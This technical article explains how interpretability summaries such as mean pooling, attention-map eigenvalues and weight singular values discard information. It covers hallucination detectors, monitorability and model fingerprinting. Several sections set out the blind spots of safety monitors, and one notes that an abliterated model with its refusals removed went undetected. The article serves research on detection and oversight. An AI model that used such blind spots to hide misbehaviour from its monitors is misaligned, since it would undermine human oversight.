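# What Interpretability Summaries Discard, and Which Safety Signals Are Lost With It

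## How a summary of a network's internals loses information

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the interest in it comes from safety. A language model can produce an acceptable answer for a bad reason, so researchers hope to find signs of deception, invented facts or a harmful request in the model's internal numbers, even when the text looks fine. There are too many of these numbers for anyone to inspect one by one. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer produces about 131 million of them for a 1,000-token text, not counting those that describe how the tokens influence one another.

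Eight kinds of summary are common in safety work: the eigenvalues of attention maps, the singular values of weight matrices, pooled scores over a long prompt, sparse features of an averaged conversational turn, sparse dictionary reconstructions, clusters and low-dimensional representations, similarity scores between models, and descriptions in words. Each gives the same summary for many different internal states. If a warning sign is a difference between two such states, it can't be recovered from the summary.

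### What there is to summarise

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds its results to this list instead of overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this running list as a shared channel, the residual stream, through which the parts of the model pass information. Activations change with every text, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed as it runs.

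Attention heads move information between tokens. For a text of T tokens, each head produces a T-by-T table called its attention map. The entry in row t and column t′ is the share of token t's attention that goes to token t′, so each row adds up to 1. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head's table has a million entries.

To find out whether activations carry information about a property, such as whether a statement is false, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that is often a single linear layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe is one kind of readout, which is any classifier or regression that an analyst fits to activations or to a summary of them. When a readout is used as a detector, its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false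 negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is one answer to this. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ as a weighted sum of learned directions, the features. In the standard version, training minimises

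‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero (this is the sparsity), and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. A popular variant, the Top-k autoencoder, drops the charge and simply keeps the k largest entries; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, is the residual.

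Principal component analysis is much older and simpler. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. An analyst keeps the first few directions and drops the rest.

### Summaries, invariances and collisions

Let x be the internal state and S the summary, so the analyst sees S(x). An invariance of S is a change g to the state that leaves the summary unchanged, so S(g(x)) = S(x) for every x.

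Suppose a detector gives each token in a text a suspicion score, and two four-token texts score (0, 0, 0, 8) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Both texts have a mean of 2, but their maxima are 8 and 2. The mean and the maximum are both invariant to reordering the scores. The mean is also invariant to any changes that add up to zero, such as adding (−2, −2, −2, 6) to the second text's scores, which turns them into the first text's. Such changes span three of the four dimensions in which the scores can vary, or T − 1 of T dimensions for a text of T tokens. The maximum loses different information, because it doesn't show how far the other scores fall below it. For example, (0, 0, 0, 8) and (7, 7, 7, 8) both have a maximum of 8.

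If the network behaves differently on the two texts, they form a collision pair for the mean. A readout that receives only the mean gets the number 2 both times, so it must flag each text with the same probability p. If the first text is harmful and the second harmless, the false positive rate on the pair is p and the false negative rate is 1 − p. These add up to 100% regardless of training data, model size or thresholds, so the mean removes the signal by construction.

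Squaring the scores before averaging them separates this pair, giving means of 16 and 4, but no transformation makes averaging separate every pair. The evidence comes from graph neural networks, which update each node of a graph by pooling over its neighbours. Like pooling over tokens, this condenses a collection in which repeats count and order does not. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) works out how much each pooling method can preserve if the elements come from a countable set and are suitably transformed first. The mean can preserve at most the proportions of the different elements, the maximum can preserve at most which elements occur, and a sum can preserve the whole collection, including repeats, if the collection has bounded size. So (0, 8) and (0, 0, 8, 8) have the same mean after any transformation, because their proportions agree, and (0, 8) and (0, 0, 0, 8) have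 the same maximum, because they contain the same distinct elements. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states without qualification that no encoding of the elements makes the mean or the maximum injective, meaning that different collections always give different results. Training cannot prevent this information loss, because it comes from the form of the operation.

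*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* also explains why averaging often works well in practice despite these collisions. In many tasks the answer depends on the proportions of the elements, and when elements are varied and seldom repeat, averaging distinguishes inputs as well as summing does.

### Four ways to lose a signal

Exact invariance, as in the collision above, is the clearest kind of loss. It follows from the summary's formula, so an analyst can often prove it on paper before running anything.

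In dilution, the signal moves the summary, but by too little to detect reliably. Suppose a harmful text has one token whose score is 8 higher than it would otherwise be, while ordinary scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Over T tokens, the mean shifts by 8/T, while the mean of an ordinary text has a standard deviation of 1/√T. The shift is therefore 8/√T standard deviations, which is 4 for a text of four tokens and 0.1 for a text of 6,400. In the longer text, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts catches about 1.3% of harmful ones. Detection is probably worse in practice, because real token scores are not independent and texts differ in topic and style in ways that do not average out with length. Dilution also slows learning. A bound in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) implies that, under mean pooling, the squared size of the training gradient falls roughly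 with the square of the share of tokens that carry a feature.

The maximum works far better on this example, since the largest of 6,400 ordinary scores would be around 3.7 and an 8 still stands out, although a token raised by only 2 would not. The maximum can also be used to pool whole activation vectors, by taking the largest value in each coordinate separately. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) proves that this kind of max pooling is optimal for keeping the signal only in the narrow case where a single signal vector has the largest value in every coordinate.

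Some summaries keep a fixed number of directions and choose the ones with the most variance. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first has a variance of 100. The second is +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one, in equal numbers and independently of the first, so its variance is 1. A summary that keeps only the first principal component retains 99% of the variance but no information about whether the answer is deceptive. A sparse autoencoder can lose information in a similar way, because its training penalizes reconstruction error, and a rare or faint direction contributes little to that error. A Top-k sparse autoencoder also discards information each time it is used, because it sets every feature ranked below the k-th to zero in z, however important that feature is to the model's next step.

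Finally, a summary can merge a rare case into a common class. Clustering does this when it replaces each state with the label of the nearest group. If ten dangerous states fall into a group of 1,000, someone who sees only the label can infer only that a state has a 1% chance of being dangerous. A detector that flags the whole group catches all ten but also raises 990 false alarms.

These kinds of loss call for different repairs. A better readout can partly compensate for dilution. If the summary is an average of whole activation vectors, for instance, a readout may find a direction along which ordinary texts hardly vary, which makes the faint shift visible. The remaining overlap between harmful and harmless texts still limits detection. A readout cannot recover information removed by an exact invariance. The same is true of a dropped component or a merged cluster once the analyst has fixed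 the components or groups, because movement along the dropped direction or inside the group does not change the summary. If the surviving part happens to correlate with the missing part, a readout can use that correlation for as long as it lasts. Otherwise the analyst has to keep more components, use finer groups, pool differently, or examine the residual.

### What processing cannot add, and what it can

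Information theory has a general statement of this limit. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether a text is harmful. The data processing inequality then says that

I(Y; S(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

for every summary S that has access to nothing except X. The two sides are equal only when X holds nothing further about Y once S(X) is known. In the four-token example, let half of all texts be harmful with scores (0, 0, 0, 8) and half harmless with scores (2, 2, 2, 2). The scores carry one bit about harm. Their maximum also carries one bit, and their mean carries none.

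Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, applies the inequality to monitors, the systems that watch a model for trouble, and adds a version for single cases. In this version, a monitor's input determines a fact if that fact holds in every run of the model that would have produced the same input. An input that is a function of another can determine no more facts than the other does, and usually determines fewer. By this definition, even a raw activation is a kind of summary. One token's activation at one layer does not determine what the model does next, because the following layer also uses the activations of earlier tokens.

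Taken alone, though, the inequality would also suggest that examining a model's activations is pointless. Denamganaï points out that someone who knows the weights can compute the activations from the text, and can recover the text from the activations because the first layer encodes each token. The text and the full set of activations therefore carry the same information about anything, so an observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by examining the activations. Real observers gain a good deal, because the information they need is often much easier to extract from the activations than from the text.

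Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, for example all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach when it receives X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it can reach when it receives nothing. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer.) The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

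I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, but processing the data can increase it when V contains only weak ones. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Given unlimited computation and a public key, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, but a language-processing program gets almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

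The same thing happens with the token scores. Suppose the 8 is equally likely to fall on any of the four tokens, and the observer is a linear readout that turns its total into a probability. Given all four raw scores, the best it can do is weight the tokens equally. Both kinds of text then give the same total, because 8 + 0 + 0 + 0 equals 2 + 2 + 2 + 2, so the usable information is zero bits. Given only the maximum, the same readout separates 8 from 2 perfectly, which gives one bit. The maximum is therefore a much better input for this observer, even though it omits which token was suspicious and how many were.

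Xu and colleagues describe such cases as invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that the inequality still holds, because a derived feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. This wording seems right, since total information and usable information are different quantities. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea by treating information as dependent on the observer throughout. Their standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish from chance, although anyone with the secret starting value can reproduce every digit. They propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a limited observer can learn from data, and show that deterministic computation can increase it.

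When a detector works better on a summary than on raw activations, the summary has not added any information about the model, and a stronger detector might do as well or better on the raw activations. Conversely, Denamganaï warns that a richer input increases how much a monitor could learn, but a monitor of limited power may not extract more from it.

### Invariances worth having

A summary can ignore some changes to a network's weights without losing information about what the network computes. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming weights, has no effect on the network's output if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x), where θ stands for the weights, ρ for the change to them and f for the network's output on input x. A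 layer of just ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same function. Another such change is adding the same constant to all of a model's final scores, which leaves the probabilities computed from them unchanged.

A summary without these invariances produces false differences. For example, comparing two weight matrices entry by entry could suggest that two networks have nothing in common when they are identical except for renumbering. Han and colleagues describe the remedy as working with equivalence classes, which means studying all the weight settings connected by such symmetries as a single object. The ideal summary would ignore these renumberings and preserve every other difference.

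Reordering the words of a sentence can reverse its meaning and change a language model's response accordingly, so no symmetry of the network justifies averaging activations over tokens. Averaging loses less information than it might seem to, because word order has already affected each token's activation before the mean is taken. The mean discards which activation belonged to which position.

Whether a summary loses useful information depends on the question being asked as well as on the network. A summary that drops the numbering of neurons loses nothing useful for predicting behaviour, but it does lose evidence of whether one company built its model by further training another's. Further training normally leaves neurons where they were, whereas the numbering in two models with separate origins would match only by accident.

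### Removed, unread or never represented

When a detector that works from a summary finds nothing, there are at least three possible explanations, each calling for a different response. In the token-score example, if the detector received only the mean, the summary removed the signal, and the analyst needs a different summary. If a linear readout received all four scores, with the 8 in a random position, the signal was present but the readout missed it, and a better readout would find it. If harmful and harmless texts both produce (2, 2, 2, 2), the scores don't distinguish them, so neither a different summary nor a better readout will help.

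Even that last case is ambiguous, because the scores are themselves a summary of activations. Only a failure to find the property in the activations could suggest that the model never represented it, and even that is weak evidence. Barez and colleagues note that a probe's low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it. A very powerful probe does not settle the matter either, since it may compute the property from other cues or fit noise in a small test set.

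A finding of "no difference" depends on both the state examined and the set of tests used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up does not distinguish them, but testing them with a magnet does. In the paper's terms, the filings belong to one equivalence class relative to the first set of tests and to two classes once the magnet is available.

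The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a property because a probe can decode it from the activations. Joshi and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both warn against this. Activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Only an intervention, such as changing that part of the activation and watching the output, can show whether the model depends on it. A summary that drops unused information may make a detector less accurate without hiding anything about why the model acts as it does.

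## Eigenvalues of attention maps used to detect hallucinations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they give fluent answers that are false or unsupported by their source material. Checking every answer against an outside source is slow, so several research groups look for warning signs in the model's attention maps. A model with a thousand attention heads produces a thousand of these maps for every text. Spectral detectors treat each map as a matrix and reduce it to its eigenvalues or to a few numbers derived from them. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line, and the full list of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum.

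### From attention map to classifier

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector named LapEigvals. It treats each attention map A as a graph in which every token is a point and every attention weight is an arrow between two points. The entry a_ij of A is the attention that token i gives to token j. In the models tested, a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so a_ij = 0 whenever j > i, which makes A lower triangular.

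The next step is to work out each token's degree, which here means the average attention it receives from itself and from all later tokens:

d_i = (sum of column i) / (T − i + 1).

The divisor is the number of positions that can attend to token i. Without it, early tokens would get larger degrees just because more tokens can attend to them. D is the diagonal matrix of these degrees, and the graph's Laplacian is L = D − A.

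Finding eigenvalues usually takes some computation, but the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are just its diagonal entries. For L these are

λ_i = d_i − a_ii,

or the average attention that token i receives minus the attention it gives itself.

For each head, LapEigvals sorts these T values and keeps the k largest (k is at most 100). It then joins the lists from all heads and layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so k = 100 gives 102,400 numbers per text. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512, and a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) learns from labelled examples to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones.

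Binkowski and colleagues hypothesised that hallucinations involve something like a bottleneck in information flow, which makes the Laplacian a natural choice. In an ordinary undirected graph, a small second eigenvalue of the Laplacian means that only weak links join two large groups of points. The eigenvalues in their formula can't be interpreted this way, because each λ_i depends on a single column of the attention map, whereas a bottleneck is a property of groups of tokens.

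### Scores on six question sets

Binkowski and colleagues had three models answer questions from six public datasets. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as correct, hallucinated or unclear. They dropped the unclear answers, trained the detector on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. The table gives the test AUROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

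| Dataset | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7,983 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| HaluEval (questions) | 10,000 | 0.874 | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| CoQA | 5,928 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.777 |
| NQ-Open | 3,610 | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.826 |
| SQuAD v2 | 9,960 | 0.791 | 0.757 | 0.795 |

LapEigvals beat the other attention-based detectors in 14 of these 18 cases. The most informative comparison is with AttnEigvals, which gives the same classifier the eigenvalues of A instead of L. Because A is also triangular, its eigenvalues are just each token's attention to itself. L also includes the attention each token receives, which raised the score for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.889. On that dataset, five Laplacian eigenvalues per head did better than 100 from AttnEigvals. The signal also seems to be spread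 across layers. When answers were sampled less randomly, the best single layer scored 0.780 on TriviaQA, while all layers together scored 0.872.

A statistical test in the same paper is less persuasive. Hallucinated and correct answers differed significantly in 91% of heads for the Laplacian eigenvalues, against 80% for Attention Score, an older detector that sums the logarithms of a map's diagonal entries. However, the test counted each head's ten largest eigenvalues as separate examples, while Attention Score had only one number per head. Having ten times as many data points makes a low p-value easier to reach even if the signal is no stronger.

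### What the eigenvalues leave out

Consider two attention maps over three tokens:

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 attends | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 attends | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Token 3 attends | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

In the first map, column 1 sums to 1.7. Three positions can attend to token 1, so its degree is 1.7 / 3 = 0.567, and subtracting its attention to itself gives 0.567 − 1 = −0.433. Column 2 sums to 1.1 over two positions, so its value is 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15. Only token 3 can attend to token 3, so its value is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. In the second map, column 1 has the same sum, so its value is also −0.433. The values for tokens 2 and 3 are 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The two maps give identical lists of values, although the last token gives itself 0.2 of its attention in the first map and 0.6 in the second.

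A head's output for a token is an average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. The two maps therefore generally lead the head to pass on different information from the last token, which the model uses to choose its next word. Many other pairs of maps also share eigenvalues. The eigenvalues stay the same if token 2's attention to token 1 rises by any small amount, token 3's attention to tokens 1 and 2 falls by that same amount each, and each token's attention to itself adjusts so that its row still sums to 1. Continuing or reversing these changes can give the last token's attention to itself any value between 0 and 1.

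Longer texts leave far more room for such changes. A 1,000-token causal map has 499,500 entries that can vary freely, given that each row must sum to 1. Its Laplacian has only 999 informative eigenvalues, because the last is always zero, and LapEigvals keeps at most 100 of them.

Sorting also discards which token each value belongs to. A map with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.65, 0.1, 0.25) gives −0.35 for token 1 and −0.30 for token 2. A map with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.85, 0.05, 0.1) gives −0.30 for token 1 and −0.35 for token 2. Their sorted lists are identical. This could matter a good deal for uses beyond detecting hallucinations. If an assistant reads a web page that contains a planted instruction, an analyst would want to know whether the model's attention went to the instruction or to the user's request, and a sorted list doesn't include that information.

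These examples concern one head at a time. For two real texts to collide exactly in the whole detector, they would have to match in all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which must be very rare. The more realistic risk is that texts on which the model behaves differently end up too close together for the classifier to separate reliably. Principal component analysis adds to this risk because it may drop the combinations of eigenvalues that carry the signal.

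### The theorem about orientation

In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove a general limit on detectors of this family. They divide each entry of the attention map by the square root of its column's total to get a rescaled map, M. Like any square matrix, M splits into a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The transpose, Mᵀ, exchanges the rows and columns of M, which reverses every arrow in the graph.

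The theorem covers any score computed from the singular values of M or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. Singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Every such score is the same for M and Mᵀ, so it can't be used to tell which way the arrows point.

M and Mᵀ have the same symmetric part because exchanging them leaves their sum unchanged. To compare their singular values, we can place M and Mᵀ in opposite corners of a larger matrix and fill the other two corners with zeros. The nonzero eigenvalues of this larger matrix are the nonzero singular values of M and their negatives. Reordering its rows and columns in the same way swaps M with Mᵀ without changing the eigenvalues, so M and Mᵀ must have the same singular values. In the smallest example, which has two tokens, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) and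 the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) represent attention in opposite directions, but both have singular values 1 and 0.

Dahlem and colleagues also bound how much any smoothly varying score can depend on orientation. If a score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the matrix, its values for M and Mᵀ differ by at most 2L times the size of the antisymmetric part. A nearly symmetric map therefore has little orientation for such a score to detect.

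The mathematics is sound, but it matters less for today's chat models than the paper suggests. In a causal model, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Unless each token attends only to itself, the transposed map would have tokens attending to later ones, which is impossible under the causal mask, so a detector never has to distinguish a map from its transpose. The symmetric part of a causal map is enough to rebuild the whole map, by doubling the entries below the diagonal, keeping the diagonal and setting the rest to zero. The detector loses information only afterwards, when it keeps just the spectrum. Orientation can matter in models such as BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions.

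The theorem probably doesn't apply to LapEigvals. Dahlem and colleagues list it among the affected methods, but they describe its graph as symmetrised and its degrees as unnormalised, and neither description fits the formula above. Transposing the map with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) changes its LapEigvals values from −0.25 and 0 to 0 and 0, so the score depends on orientation. It has other invariances, as the three-token maps show.

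The paper's experiments don't settle how much orientation helps detect hallucinations, because the coefficient they use, G, is also the same for M and Mᵀ. G is the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole matrix, and ordinary singular values already partly reflect this asymmetry. On most combinations of four small models and three benchmarks, G was a weak detector by itself, scoring between 0.53 and 0.63. It reached 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.78 for Flan-T5's decoder on HaluEval. Adding G to features from the symmetric side raised the score by only 0.012 on average, with a statistically clear gain in five of 15 cases.

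### Different graphs with the same spectrum

Dahlem and colleagues also prove that an analyst who could use every score unaffected by transposition would lose only orientation. Any fixed list of eigenvalues or singular values loses more.

Some detectors do build a symmetric graph. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) replaces each attention map A with (A + Aᵀ)/2 and uses the Laplacian of the result to look for faulty tool calls, such as calls to a function that doesn't exist. If token 2 gives 0.1 of its attention to token 1, and token 3 gives 0.2 to token 1 and 0.6 to token 2, the Laplacian's eigenvalues are about 0, 0.22 and 0.68. Swapping the 0.1 and the 0.6 doesn't change the eigenvalues, because the new graph is the old one with tokens 1 and 3 renumbered. But renumbering tokens, unlike renumbering neurons, isn't harmless. In this example, the last token now gives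 0.7 of its attention to itself instead of 0.2.

Two graphs are called cospectral if they have the same spectrum, which can happen even when no renumbering turns one into the other. An analyst who has only the spectrum of such graphs can't tell which one produced it. The standard small example is a star with four arms and a square with a separate fifth point. If each link has weight 1, the table of links for either graph has eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2, though only the star is connected. The Laplacian eigenvalues of these two graphs differ, but other pairs share all their Laplacian eigenvalues.

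Noël's detector can give different scores to two maps with the same spectrum, because only one of its four features, the second-smallest eigenvalue, comes from the spectrum alone. The other three also use the model's activations.

### What averaging over heads hides

Noël merges all the heads in a layer into one graph before taking the Laplacian. The formula weights each head by its total attention, but every row of an attention map adds up to 1, so every head has the same total and the weighted average is a plain average. If one head gives 0.9 of its attention to some token and another gives it 0.1, the result is the same as if both gave 0.5.

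In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) looked at how much attention each generated token gives to the token just before it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, and it said a falcon, when the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, most heads gave little attention to the preceding token throughout the answer. Head 25 gave it a lot, except at the word "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply.

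Across many TruthfulQA questions, the head with the highest average attention to preceding tokens clearly separated correct from incorrect answers, but averaging over all heads largely obscured the difference. Dilution is probably part of the reason, since a drop of 0.32 in one of 32 heads lowers the average by only 0.01. Opposite changes in two heads could also cancel exactly.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then improved Attention Score in stages. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much discarding the answers a detector rates least reliable improves the quality of the rest. Across 12 datasets, the original method averaged 0.069. Ignoring the prompt's tokens raised this to 0.101, and using only the selected heads raised it to 0.144. Selecting heads raised the score from 0.232 to 0.414 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but lowered it from 0.117 to −0.043 on SAMSum, a dialogue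 summarisation dataset. Their complete detector reached 0.413, but it also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, so this result can't be attributed to the attention heads alone.

LapEigvals avoids this problem by keeping a separate list for each head. But it then needs labelled examples to learn which heads matter, and a classifier trained on one model won't work on another with a different number of heads or layers.

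### What a good benchmark score establishes

Despite these invariances, LapEigvals scores 0.889 on TriviaQA, so the information left after sorting and trimming does help predict which answers in that dataset are wrong. Anyone who only wants to flag doubtful trivia answers may not care what else is missing. But we can't tell from the score why the prediction works or whether it would hold elsewhere.

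Answer length is the first confound to rule out. Dahlem and colleagues found that the number of tokens in the answer, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. To correct for this, they compared answers only with others of similar length and removed any remaining linear trend with length. The correction lowered some detectors' scores by as much as 0.28. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier using three spectral features of the rescaled maps still scored 0.72 on HaluEval, but only 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu. Even the HaluEval score depends mostly on answers of medium length, since almost none of the shortest answers there are hallucinated and almost all of the longest are.

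The 0.96 doesn't transfer directly to LapEigvals, which Dahlem and colleagues did not run. They fed the models answers supplied by the benchmark, while Binkowski and colleagues let the models write their own, which may differ less in length. But length can still affect LapEigvals. Dividing by the number of attending positions stops the degrees from growing with the text, yet the 100 largest values out of 2,000 will tend to be higher than the 100 largest out of 200. The baselines in the LapEigvals paper are all attention scores, so they don't show how well length alone would have done.

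Simple attention statistics explain the LapEigvals result by definition, because every eigenvalue is an average of attention received minus one entry of the map. Despite the name, the formula doesn't measure the overall shape of the graph. Dahlem and colleagues found something similar for conductance, a measure of how easily attention crosses the weakest division between two groups of tokens. They compared each map with randomised maps in which every token received the same total attention as before. Measured against these, conductance was barely better than chance, at 0.51 to 0.57. The second singular value still scored 0.72 to 0.80, so some spectral features do carry more information than how much attention each token receives.

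LapEigvals uses the attention maps of the whole text, including the question, so its classifier could do well by recognising the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the answer. When it is trained on one dataset and used on another, its scores fall about as much as those of competing methods, and all of them transfer poorly to TruthfulQA. These drops would be expected if part of the signal is specific to the dataset, although TruthfulQA's small size could also explain the poor transfer to it.

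The direction of a signal can reverse between benchmarks. In experiments by Dahlem and colleagues, hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval, with attention concentrated on a few tokens, but high conductance on MedHallu. A threshold set on HaluEval would therefore tend to flag the wrong answers on MedHallu. The researchers used the true labels to choose the better direction each time, so their reported scores measure whether a signal exists, not how well a finished detector would work.

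Headline figures for newer detectors can also mislead. Noël reports that a single feature catches 98.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's faulty tool calls (213 of 217). Its precision is 23.6%, so it flagged roughly 900 of the 1,000 calls in the test. Flagging 900 calls at random would have caught about 195 of the faulty ones, and the feature's AUROC of 0.541 is only slightly better than chance. A combination of five features does much better on Mistral 7B, catching 82.1% of faulty calls with 60.5% precision and an AUROC of 0.900.

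Other recent work changes what the spectrum measures. EigenTrack, described in Ettori's *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), tracks the spectra of hidden activations as the model writes and doesn't use attention maps. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) keeps the maps but argues that ordinary singular values mislead because of attention sinks, early tokens that receive a large share of attention. If every token attends only to the first one, they all receive the same information, yet the largest singular value is as high as it can be. The paper therefore weights each token by the attention it receives before computing the spectrum. The largest eigenvalue is then always 1, and the others measure how far differences between tokens survive the attention step. In the paper's comparison of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a score based on the Laplacian's diagonal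 depended least on sinks, perhaps because its degrees are normalised. The criticism therefore hardly applies to LapEigvals.

Viganò and colleagues put several of these signals into the same unsupervised detector, which combines attention with word probabilities. Their own signal had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.383 on question answering and 0.507 on summarisation, against 0.328 and 0.410 for one based on LapEigvals. The LapEigvals version omits the trained classifier, so this doesn't test the method as published. It also scored below measures that need no attention maps. The average uncertainty of the model's next-word probabilities scored 0.372 on question answering, and perplexity, which reflects how low a probability the model gave its own words, scored 0.456 on summarisation. The new signal beat both, though only narrowly on question answering.

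## Singular values of weight matrices used to judge a model

A summary of a model's weights can be computed without prompts, unlike a summary of its attention maps. This makes it attractive to anyone looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The usual summary is the list of singular values of each weight matrix. Researchers have used it to predict how well a model performs, to identify which model another was derived from, and to look for harmful fine-tuning.

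### Gains without directions

Every weight matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal input directions, the columns of U are orthogonal output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. An input along v_i comes out along u_i, scaled by the singular value σ_i. The singular values give only these scaling factors, not the input and output directions they belong to.

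Let W = UΣVᵀ, and let P and Q be matrices that permute or rotate coordinates. Then PWQ = (PU)Σ(QᵀV)ᵀ. Permutations and rotations keep perpendicular directions perpendicular, so this is a valid singular value decomposition of PWQ, with the same Σ as W.

The matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) both have singular values 3 and 1. If the first input coordinate measures a request's harmfulness and the second its length, diag(3, 1) triples the harm signal and leaves the length signal unchanged, while diag(1, 3) does the reverse. Swapping the two rows and the two columns turns one matrix into the other. This doesn't change what the model computes if the neighbouring layers are reordered to match, but if they aren't, the two matrices can form a collision pair.

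Analysts often compress the list further, into a single number. Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix really uses. One common definition divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which gives about 1.75 for both matrices above. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value, which gives 10/9 for both.

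### Tracing where a model came from

Someone who copies a model can disguise it by renumbering its internal coordinates. They can also alter the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix C and W_K by the inverse transpose of C changes both matrices a great deal but leaves every attention score the same.

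*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) built a fingerprint that neither disguise changes. It combines the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ with the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K. C cancels in W_Q W_Kᵀ, and renumbering only permutes its rows and columns, so its singular values stay the same. The eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K are also unchanged. The method takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, scales each list to unit length, and compares two models by summing the absolute differences.

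Models derived from Qwen2.5-7B or Llama2-7B were at a distance of less than 21 from their parent, and unrelated models were at a distance of more than 34. On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models, the method was 99.6% accurate with a threshold of 24. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because it performed best on this benchmark, but any value from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy.

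Small changes to the weights can't change the fingerprint much. By Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix Δ to W shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of Δ. This helps to establish a model's origin but makes it harder to tell whether the model is still safe. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and an "abliterated" version, edited to stop it refusing harmful requests, were both at a distance of 0.6330 from the base model. The fingerprint may have missed the edit because it leaves out the matrices that abliteration usually changes, rather than because it relies on singular values.

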